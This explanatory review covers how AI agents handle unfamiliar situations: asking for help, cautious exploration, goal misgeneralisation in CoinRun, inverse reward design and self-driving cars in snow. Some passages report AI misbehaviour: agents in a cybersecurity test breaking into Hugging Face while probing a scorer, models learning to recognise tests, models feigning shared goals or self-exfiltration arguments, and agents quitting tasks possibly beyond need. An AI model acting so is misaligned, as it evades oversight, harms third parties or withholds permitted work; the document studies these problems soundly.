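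*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to worlds where an agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, as braking does. The average shortfall in reward and the rate of questions both fall towards zero, though the total number of questions can still grow. For example, an agent that asked 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million would have cut its rate from 1% to 0.1%.

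Such an agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but it asks when its situation is unlike those it already knows about. This works only if advice carries over between similar situations, an assumption called local generalisation. If x is the present situation and x′ is one where the mentor has shown what to do, then

payoff in x of the mentor's action for x − payoff in x of the mentor's action for x′ ≤ K · distance(x, x′),

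where K is a constant. For example, a mentor may have shown the car how to drive when it could see 20 m. If K is 0.001 per metre, copying that action when the car can see 18 m lowers its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

The assumption fails if the description of the situation omits something important. Black ice looks similar to a wet road on camera, but copying the driving that was safe on the wet road could be fatal on the ice. A description that includes grip might satisfy the assumption. Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm for irreversible worlds isn't meant for practical use, and that its need for exact distances between situations is unrealistic. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from someone who drives too fast in snow will do the same.

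### Learning alone

A system without a mentor needs another source of safety. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has a policy from earlier training and can always abstain. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives at most 1 but can lead to a loss of any size. The agent sees the policy's reward only when it follows the policy. It can measure how far each situation is from a central, fully familiar one, where the policy is known to do well.

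Some caution is provably necessary when extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar situation is infinite. In that case, for some reward functions, an agent that always follows its policy on the first step, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, has infinite expected regret.

Caution doesn't always work. Suppose that every situation is very unfamiliar, and that the policy either works everywhere or fails disastrously in such situations. The agent may suffer a huge loss if it tries the policy even once, but may miss a reward of 1 at every step if it never does. No algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will fall to zero in both cases.

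Between these extremes, cautious exploration can succeed if rewards change smoothly, so that a slightly less familiar situation is at most slightly worse. The agent draws a boundary around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. It divides the region inside into small cells and tries its policy in each cell it visits. It stops trying in a cell once

average reward so far + margin of error + largest possible variation within the cell < 0.

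The boundary limits how bad any single mistake can be. If the agent plans to make T decisions, the boundary lies at a distance of ln T, which is 6.9 for a thousand decisions and 13.8 for a million. As T grows, the boundary expands and a smaller share of situations falls beyond it, so the agent's average regret falls towards zero, as long as the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

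The fall may be far too slow to be useful. With n numbers describing each situation, and leaving aside logarithmic factors and the situations outside the boundary, the guaranteed average regret shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(n + 2)).

When one number describes each situation, a system needs 1,000 times as many decisions to cut its average shortfall from the best action to a tenth. With ten numbers it needs a trillion times as many, and a camera image contains many thousands of numbers.

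A whiteout breaks most of the other assumptions. Successive moments in a storm are not independent. Rewards can drop suddenly, since moving a car one metre can take it from safety to over the edge of an embankment. Most importantly, the theorem assumes the agent has a fallback that carries no penalty in any situation, and there may be none on a motorway in a whiteout. The theorem also doesn't rule out accidents, because it allows mistakes inside the boundary that are bad but not catastrophic relative to the number of decisions the agent will make.

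### A robot that asks which bowl

Many of the questions a system asks a person are about what the person meant rather than about danger. If someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter, a wrong guess could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method for deciding when such a robot should ask.

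In KnowNo, a language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and KnowNo records the probability the model gives each one. KnowNo keeps every option above a certain probability. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, but if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

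The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a list with a guaranteed chance of containing the right answer. Ren and colleagues collected 400 examples with known answers and gave each the score

1 − probability the model gave to the right option.

For a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo ranks the 400 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st. If that score is 0.8 (an invented value), every option with a probability of at least 0.2 stays on the shortlist. This works because a new case's score, if the case comes from the same source, is equally likely to take any place among the 401. The right option is on the shortlist whenever that score is one of the lowest 341, and the chance of this is 341/401, just over 85%. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cut-off to allow for an unlucky set of examples. For tasks with several steps, each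 example's score comes from the step where the model gave the right option the lowest probability, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, but a worse model leads to longer shortlists and more questions. KnowNo met its 85% target on kitchen tasks with both Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 tended to favour particular letters whatever the question. KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

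In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, of which it knew only some. Over 50 trials, the arm completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which kept adding options until their combined probability was high enough, had about the same success but asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. KnowNo reduced the number of questions, but a person still had to be available nearly all the time.

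KnowNo's guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the 400 examples, so it covers ambiguity in familiar kitchens but not a flooded kitchen. Ren and colleagues also assume that the scene description is correct, the robot can carry out the chosen step and the person answers accurately.

### Keeping options open while thinking

A robot can pause to ask about a bowl on a counter, but a drone in flight keeps moving while it waits for an answer. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem a year after KnowNo in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. A fast detector compares each scene with stored scenes from normal operation. If it finds no similar scene, it calls a slower language model, which decides whether the drone can carry on or should take one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a field.

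The drone must still be able to reach those fallbacks while the language model is working, so its planner calculates a route to each one. All the routes start with the same stretch, which lasts at least as long as the model's maximum delay. The drone flies along this stretch until the answer arrives, usually slowing down. Sinha and colleagues prove that it will then reach the chosen fallback within a fixed time if the model answers within the allowed delay and the planner has an accurate description of how the drone moves.

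In 500 simulated flights that allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to respond, the drone reached the chosen fallback every time. An earlier planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that started looking for a route only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. In a demonstration, a real drone diverted to another landing spot because a second drone was sitting on the planned one. When an unfamiliar keyboard lying nearby set off the detector, the language model correctly decided that the drone could land as planned.

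The 100% success rate measures whether the drone reached the fallback that the language model chose, not whether the choice was right. Sinha and colleagues tested the model's judgement separately, on written descriptions of unusual situations for an air taxi. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous situations and 10% of the harmless ones.

The drone's computer could run the language part of the detector in about 0.03 seconds. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average to answer, and GPT-4 took 18.9. A car at 100 km/h would travel over 500 m while waiting for GPT-4, and could pass the only exit. Newer models have different speeds, but those that reason at length about hard cases will still need time. Sinha and colleagues suggest limiting the length of the model's answer, or having the system automatically select a fallback if the answer is late.

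A car in a whiteout would similarly need to keep both the exit and the shoulder within reach while choosing between them. But the drone's guarantee depends on having somewhere it can stay safely, such as a hover zone. A car on a motorway may have to travel some distance to find such a place, and slowing down to gain time increases the risk of being hit from behind.

### Agents that quit

By 2025, language models were also acting through software, sending payments or changing files, and many of their actions were hard to undo. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents would behave more safely if told when to quit. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving bank accounts, medical records, smart locks and other tools. The requests were harmless but left out something important.

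In one example, a user asks the agent to send their entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, and the note contains two addresses. With the standard instructions, the agent assumed the first address was correct and sent the money. With instructions that merely allowed it to quit, it noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. A third set of instructions told it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action, or if it lacked the information to act safely. With these, it stopped and asked which address to use.

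Another language model scored each attempt for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 3. Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The effect varied a great deal between models, as these five show:

| Model | Safety, standard instructions | Safety, detailed quitting instructions | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
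|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | +0.06 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because it combines very different models. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Among the six open-weight models, most of which rarely quit, safety rose by only about 0.15 and helpfulness rose slightly.

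Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of the tasks and lost almost no helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. That is plausible, since Claude's helpfulness score started at only about 1, which on their scale means a small chance of having done what the user wanted. But all 144 tasks were designed to be risky, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

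The study also doesn't show that the option to quit caused the improvement. The detailed instructions repeatedly mention safety and negative consequences, and a general reminder to be careful might have worked as well. Plaut, who supervised the study, acknowledges that it lacked this comparison and says the team plans to add it. Qwen3-32B did the scoring, simulated the tools and was also one of the models tested. The finding is still useful to developers, because they can add a few sentences to an agent's instructions with almost no effort, even without knowing which part of them helps.

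Under the full instructions, agents were not supposed to quit if they had a definitely safe action available or could safely gather more information first. For example, an agent unsure about the Bitcoin address could look for an earlier payment before bothering the user.

### Late help and too many questions

When an agent asks for help, the help may arrive too late. In the earlier example, a car at 100 km/h would hit the stationary truck before anyone could read a question. Plaut accepts that people respond slowly and proposes that an agent should act cautiously until help arrives. For the car, this means slowing down first, then asking about decisions that allow more time, such as whether to leave the road at the next exit.

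Help that arrives on time can still be useless. The person in the kitchen knows which bowl they meant, but a remote operator watching a car's camera in a whiteout sees the same white frame as the car. The operator can help only if they know something the car doesn't, such as where the snow ends or whether the police have closed the road. The earlier calculation assumed that the helper always knows the answer, so it overstates the value of asking someone who is also guessing.

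Frequent questions are expensive even when the answers are good. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes two minutes. The company then needs at least 33 people answering all the time. If a snowstorm makes 300 of the cars ask within the same five minutes, it needs 120. A company that staffs for an average day will have too few helpers in a storm.

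Plaut replies that letting agents choose when to ask makes supervision more practical, because one person can supervise many systems instead of constantly watching one. For high-stakes uses, he argues that nobody should deploy agents they can't supervise at least in part, though he expects commercial pressure to deploy them anyway. But letting agents choose saves work only if they choose well, and even a good detector of new situations raises mostly false alarms when those situations are rare.

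A developer can also reduce the number of questions the system asks by giving it a better fallback. If a road authority builds refuges beside the motorway, and the car has their locations, the penalty for stopping might fall from 30 to 2. A question with a penalty of 5 is then no longer worth asking, and the car can pull in and wait for the snow to pass.

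## Keeping the right goal in a new situation

A self-driving car can lose its competence in a whiteout. Its network might turn the white frames into random steering, for example, so that the car weaves off the road. Or, like the car with excellent radar described earlier, it might steer well and use that skill to keep up its speed. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this second failure goal misgeneralisation: a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They think it may be the more dangerous failure, because a capable system can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes accidents.

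A system can pursue the wrong goal in a new situation even when its developers chose a good reward. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this problem, goal misgeneralisation, from goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers or users give a system is a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment it cites, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. A system with a misspecified goal can score highly on its training reward while doing the wrong thing, whereas a system whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly even on that reward.

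### The coin and the wall

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. A collision kills the player, the level ends after 1,000 steps, and only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes.

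Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels of this kind. According to Plaut, such an agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still jumped gaps and avoided monsters, but it usually ran past the coin to the wall at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward in training, so the data did not distinguish between them, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity and says that many training strategies risk the same outcome.

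An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it often, because the coin may lie on its route. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it had partly learned the right goal. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Their agent missed it less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on its behaviour.

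The agent's exact goal is also hard to identify. The agent consisted of an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which predicted how much reward would follow. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned something like "go right", while the critic had learned something like "be at the wall".

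Langosco and colleagues also propose a test of whether a system is pursuing a goal or only repeating a habit. They compare two explanations of its path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ P(goal) · P(τ | goal),

p_device(τ) = Σ P(rule) · P(τ | rule).

The test compares the probability that a system is pursuing a goal (p_agent) with the probability that it is following "rules", which are fixed ways of choosing actions that serve no particular goal. A system counts as having misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low but p_agent is the higher of the two on average. In a small grid world, one policy reliably went to where the goal used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another policy had memorised a route and moved at random elsewhere, and its probability was 0.07. The test requires a list of possible goals, and the researchers concede that the calculation quickly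 becomes intractable in large environments.

An agent can learn a wrong goal even if that goal matches the right one imperfectly during training. In another game, an agent used keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was nearly always sensible. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. In a maze game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem. That is an error only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training had not distinguished between these goals.

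More varied training helps. The CoinRun agent pursued the coin much better when 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner, and the agents relied on its location until it could appear across quite a large region.

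In these experiments, a person had to think of moving the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates part of that work by letting an adversary choose training levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the coin is moved in one level in 10,000, ignoring it there barely lowers the agent's average score, but the adversary will keep choosing such levels until the agent learns to fetch the coin. Choosing levels with low scores instead works less well, because the adversary may choose levels where no agent could score highly. The paper reports that the method reduces goal misgeneralisation, though the adversary can only choose levels that the game can generate.

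### Asking for help with the coin

An agent whose developers never moved the coin during training might still notice something odd and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using 1,000 levels with moved coins. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and an expert agent on levels with moved coins. The first agent could ask the expert which move to make next.

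Some rules had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. All of them did better than no help, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. An OOD detector that scored how unusual each scene was did better than these rules. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, also beat them and roughly matched the detector.

To see how much better an asking rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on levels with moved coins, which a developer could not normally do. Both did far better than the other methods. The first used the game image and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second used only the ordinary agent's internal features. It asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and tended to ask near ledges, where coins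 often lay.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. The evidence only suggests this, since the rule may have relied on ledges because they were easier to learn. But their conclusion is consistent with the finding that a visible coin made no difference to the critic. If they are right, no detector that relies on those features can register that the coin has moved. A car might likewise fail to register anything that never affected its reward in training.

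In later work by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarises, the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked when its most likely action had too low a probability, and under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at each step. The sophisticated OOD detectors mentioned earlier did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask.

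Asking with a fixed probability at each step works because the longer the agent goes without the coin, the more likely it is to have asked. At 0.5% per step, it will have asked by step 50 in 22% of levels and by step 500 in 92%. An agent that hits the coin early usually finishes without asking, while one stuck at the wall eventually gets help. Trinh and colleagues had used the same rule as their random baseline, and it performed strongly in both studies. Plaut points out that the rule works only because reaching the wall does no harm. A car using it could hit the truck before asking for help.

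Language models also struggle to judge when to ask. Scale Labs tested them on programming and database tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that they could discover only as they worked. The score combines precision P, the share of a model's questions that concern a real gap, with recall R, the share of gaps it asks about:

score = 2 · P · R / (P + R).

A model that asks 20 questions to cover four gaps scores 0.33, while one that asks a single question and covers only one of the gaps scores 0.40. No leading model recovered more than a fraction of its performance with full information. Some were confidently wrong and never detected a gap, and others detected their own uncertainty but made the mistake anyway.

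### A vase on the counter

In CoinRun, the researchers had defined the reward, so there was a right answer. Plaut describes a case in which the training data don't settle what the goal is. A robot learns to make coffee on a counter that only ever holds mugs and ingredients. In use, it finds a vase there. The robot can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase is bad, harmless or even good, and more examples without a vase would not help. Developers could add vases to the training, but not every object that might stand on a counter.

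*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposes that a robot should treat its stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a complete definition of it. By Bayes' rule,

P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) · P(true reward).

The inference depends on how designers choose rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that a designer is likely to choose a stated reward if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by the true reward.

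Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the coffee robot's stated reward is 10 points for a cup of coffee, minus 1 for each second. It can reach across the counter in 2 seconds and break the vase, or go round in 6 seconds. By the stated reward, reaching across wins by 8 points to 4. But the designer never had to consider vases, so the stated reward would have worked equally well in training whatever a vase was worth. The robot therefore learns nothing about vases from it. Suppose it begins with three equally likely possibilities:

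| True value of breaking the vase | Reach across | Go round |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 13 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| −12 | −4 | 4 |

Reaching across still has the higher average, 5.7 against 4. A robot that compares the worst cases will go round, because 4 is better than −4. In inverse reward design, the robot must therefore work out what the stated reward leaves open and then plan cautiously about it. It can be less cautious about spilling coffee, which could happen in training. If the designer had wanted spills, a stated reward that discouraged them would have produced bad behaviour in training, so the designer would probably have chosen a different reward.

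Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with grass, dirt, lava and a target. The designer wrote a reward for a training map without lava, and the robot then had to cross a map with lava. A robot using inverse reward design and cautious planning avoided the lava, even in versions where it had no label for lava and had to work from raw observations.

A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider may achieve very little in a cluttered kitchen. In a whiteout, every action may lead to an outcome whose value training didn't settle, so the robot can't use this rule to choose between actions unless it can also judge how bad each one might be. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, such as comparing worst cases or preferring actions whose possible rewards vary little, and these methods may favour different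 actions.

Asking would often be better. If the robot loses 1 point for asking about the vase and then acts on the answer, it scores 7.3 on average, more than either action achieves without asking. Plaut therefore wants agents to be uncertain about their true objective, since this gives them a reason to ask. But a robot that considers only the worst case would not ask, because if the answer were that the vase is precious, it would end up with 3 points instead of the 4 it gets by going round without asking. Plaut also concedes that an agent that already has the wrong goal would hide its uncertainty, so he proposes asking for help as part of training, not as a way to catch a bad agent later.

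### Finding what the first description missed

A system that goes round a vase can put off deciding what the vase is worth. One alignment researcher argued in 2026 that AI systems will have to answer such questions themselves, and called the ability to do so value generalisation. The goal "prevent human suffering" is clear enough in ordinary cases, but nobody can define "human" or "suffering" for every possible future, such as one that contains imperfect digital copies of people. Scientists can revise or drop a concept that stops working, as biologists did with the idea of a vital force, but a system that dropped "suffering" because the concept no longer helped it predict anything would have abandoned its goal.

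On this account, people deal with a new case in roughly three stages. They notice that it doesn't fit their usual description, find the important features the description left out, and then weigh those features to reach a verdict. In the whiteout, a driver might first think "the lane lines have gone, so stop". A driver who senses this is inadequate may realise it ignores the truck behind, and can then compare stopping with creeping forward. The researcher thinks language models are already good at weighing considerations but depend on someone else to supply the right ones.

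One example is an informal test of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, based on an old story in which Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. In the test, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this one isn't a real human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. A third person disagrees, and Claude sided with that person. Claude recognised the resemblance to the story and suggested that the listener should have used a plucked bird, but it never raised the possibility that the small, pale fellow was a plucked bird.

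One answer to one prompt shows very little. "Fellow" usually means a person, and the researcher admits that the wording was misleading. Many people might have answered as Claude did, but nobody tested this by giving them the same prompt. A model that suspected a hidden chicken in every story would also be tiresome, like an OOD detector that raises too many false alarms. A better test would use many stories with stronger and weaker clues, including some where the fellow is human, and give them to people as well as models.

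A critic of the proposal also objected that a model reading a short phrase gets far less information than a person who sees the chicken, so the failure may lie in the description rather than in the model's reasoning. The researcher agreed that a system trained to describe scenes would solve this case, but expected it to fail in others, because describing a scene correctly is an unsolved problem. He also acknowledged that optimists can read the evidence as showing that models keep improving at each skill, while sceptics can read it as showing that each improvement only covers the latest failure.

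The same critic asked how anyone would verify that an AI's actions meet its moral goals. The researcher answered that a good theory of generalisation would make this testable and partly provable, but no such theory exists yet. He also warns that a system able to extend its values to new cases would probably be better at extending its other knowledge, and so more capable in general. He would rather take that risk early, while models are weaker.

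### Broader training for values

The obvious alternative is to train models on more of the decisions that matter. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. If its training images show forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but falls between familiar examples. A six-tined fork falls just outside them, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below is much further away. The post argues that expecting a model trained as a chatbot to make good decisions about running the world is like expecting the network to recognise that wooden fork.

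The post suggests adding difficult decisions directly to the training. For example, a user might argue convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster, or the model might realise that it could influence people to run the world in ways they would like better. The training should also vary irrelevant details, such as the length and setting of each story, so that the model doesn't base its decision on them. According to the post, this would probably help but not solve the problem alone. If a model's other training rewards seeking power, a few examples in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant may not stop it from reasoning its way to a different goal.

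A commenter on the post said that Anthropic seemed to have tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made the model better at recognising tests. The post's author agreed that the attempt looked like bad news, though more varied examples might help. The problem resembles the one in CoinRun, because "behave well" and "behave well in anything that looks like a test" earn the same reward in training. Examples that look artificial may therefore teach the second rule. Plaut describes the change from supervised to unsupervised work as itself a distribution shift, and a very important one for a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals.

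Another commenter asked what the dimensions of such training would be. Tines are easy to count, but nobody knows how to measure the distance between two moral decisions. Even a small extension in a space with very many dimensions could also require an enormous number of examples. The author had no full answer. A model trained to be honest might learn to be honest in general, or only when somebody can check.

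Others think that much of the problem is already solved, because language models learn from so much human writing. On this view, a model absorbs human values from the text and can extend them to new situations about as far as people can. This is a good reply to the coffee robot example as it stands, because a robot with a language model would know that people usually don't want their vases broken. But the people who wrote the text also cut corners when they expect nobody to find out, and later training may reward behaviour that conflicts with the values the model has absorbed. Knowing what people want also differs from having it as a goal. Claude could discuss Plato's definition fluently, and a model with bad goals could presumably do the same.

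### Does competence carry further than goals?

One argument holds that training teaches reasoning more reliably than it teaches care for people. Reasoning well helps with nearly every task, so even a badly designed task tends to teach some of it. Caring about people raises the score only where the designers have arranged for it to, and may lower it elsewhere. For example, if the people who rate a model's answers prefer flattery, an honest model will score lower than a flattering one.

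A model is also more likely to notice mistakes in its reasoning than mistakes in its goals. Suppose it has learned the false rule that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. If it uses a wrong logarithm to design a bridge, the result won't fit the rest of the calculation, and the model has a reason to find the error whatever its goal is. If it has instead learned to want people to depend on it, no calculation will come out wrong. The model could compare its values with what people say they want, but it will correct its values only if it already wants the two to match. Similarly, people try to calm their nerves before an exam because nerves hinder them, but few think using contraception is a mistake just because evolution favoured having children.

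There are also reasons to expect the opposite. *Broadening the training set for alignment* notes that people can sometimes apply their goals to a new situation as soon as they are able to understand and influence it. A driver in their first whiteout already knows that nobody should get hurt and only has to learn how to prevent it. Competence can also be fragile. The letter-string models described earlier failed on a new pair of familiar operations, and Langosco and colleagues use a change in image contrast to illustrate lost competence in CoinRun.

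CoinRun shows that an agent can remain competent in a new situation without pursuing the intended goal. But its agent had never learned anything about coins or people outside the game, so it is weak evidence about a model trained on human writing. Plaut knew of no demonstration of goal misgeneralisation outside video games and no systematic study of it in language models. Such a study would have to establish which situations are new to a model, which is difficult because most of the training data are secret. A situation absent from the model's later training may still be common in the web text it was first trained on.

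Incidents outside the laboratory are hard to classify for a similar reason. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. The agents were clearly competent, and nobody had intended the attack, but how to classify it depends on what their training rewarded. If it rewarded high scores however the agents got them, the goal was misspecified. If it rewarded only honest work and the agents learned to care about the scorer anyway, the goal misgeneralised, and correcting the reward would not have prevented the attack.

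## How automated cars handle whiteouts and other rare events

Companies that run driverless taxis deal with extreme weather mostly by keeping their cars off the road. Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026 because forecasters expected heavy rain and flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Keeping a parked car at its depot is easy, but if a snow squall arrives while a car is carrying passengers, the car has to detect the change and end the trip safely.

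### What the car can still detect

Many driverless cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Wolfram Burgard of the Toyota Research Institute said in *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars* that cameras supply the meaning of a scene, lidar supplies distances and radar supplies speeds. Snow affects each sensor differently.

In a whiteout, a camera loses contrast because snowflakes scatter light on its way from the scene. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so its light has to cross the snow twice. Suppose a whiteout leaves 5% of the contrast at 20 m, roughly the distance at which a person can no longer see a car. Only about 0.25% of the laser light (5% of 5%) would then survive the round trip over that distance. By this rough calculation, a lidar that can just detect a truck at 200 m in clear air would detect it only within about 17 m in the whiteout.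 Flakes near the sensor also reflect pulses, and the software may mistake them for solid objects. If it discards scattered reflections to avoid this, it may also discard some from real objects.

Car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, thousands of times longer than lidar's, and dry falling snow barely weakens them over such distances. Radar could therefore detect the truck well before the camera or lidar. But it gives a coarse picture that doesn't show painted lines and may not distinguish a stopped truck from a metal sign beside the road. A car with good radar could safely exceed the 23 km/h calculated earlier for a human driver only if the radar also reliably detected a person standing next to a crashed car.

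If no sensor receives a usable signal from the truck, reasoning can't recover the missing information. Without another sensor that can detect the truck, the car can only allow for the possibility that one is there and slow down. In other cases, the sensors capture the information but the software can't interpret it. An image of a flooded street, for example, may contain plenty of evidence of deep water that a network has never learned to use. Better training or reasoning can help in such cases.

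When snow hides the lane lines from its cameras, an automated car can still locate them using a detailed map and an accurate estimate of its own position. Following them may still be a mistake if other drivers have made new tracks through the snow.

### Leaving the design domain

An operational design domain sets out where and when an automated car is meant to drive. Gill Pratt, who runs the Toyota Research Institute, told Ross that it covers geography, weather, traffic and speed. A company might, for example, allow its cars to drive in light snow on city streets at up to 50 km/h. The car then needs a measurable definition of "light snow", based on measurements such as lidar range and wheel slip.

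Suppose a car sets out in light snow, inside its domain. As the snow thickens, its lidar range shrinks and its wheels begin to slip, so it slows down. Eventually one of the measurements passes the limit, and the car has to end the trip. It then has to find a place to stop in conditions its engineers did not approve it for. The limit therefore needs a margin, so that the car starts looking for a place to stop while it can still drive safely. For example, if visibility falls from 200 m to 20 m in 30 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 400 m in that time.

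Standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A level 4 car must reach this state without a person's help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. The definition leaves open whether stopping in a traffic lane is good enough. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith describes a four-year effort to add a minimum requirement to it. Smith writes that level 3 is arguably the right classification for a car that simply pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not" while it waits for remote help.

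Waymo's cars can also get advice about particular situations by sending questions to the company's remote staff, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains.

A whiteout on a freeway is currently outside the operating domain of Waymo's cars, regardless of weather rules. The Los Angeles Times reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, and that Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere.

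### Waymo's winter programme

Sivak and Schoettle (2015), researchers at the University of Michigan, doubted that practice in good weather would prepare a self-driving car for snow. In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, they considered whether such cars should earn a licence in stages, as young drivers do in the United States. A new driver who practises by day gets better at handling the car, which leaves more attention for the difficulties of driving at night. A self-driving car has no such limit on its attention. Sivak and Schoettle argued that it either has the hardware and software for a situation or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, experience elsewhere won't help.

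This is right about sensors, since more driving in sunny weather won't extend a lidar's range in snow. It is less convincing about learned software, which can partly work in new conditions. A network that learned to recognise trucks in rain may recognise some of them in snow.

In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025), Waymo says it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. By then it had driven over 100 million miles without a human driver, more than a thousand times as far. To make up for the shortage of snow driving, it practises losing traction on closed courses and simulates rare events, such as the previous winter's snow in New Orleans.

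Waymo says its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface. When a car detects less traction, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking. Each car also shares information about local conditions with others in the city. Heaters and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. These are the right problems to work on, but Waymo gives no figures for its sensors' range in falling snow or how often its cars have had to stop.

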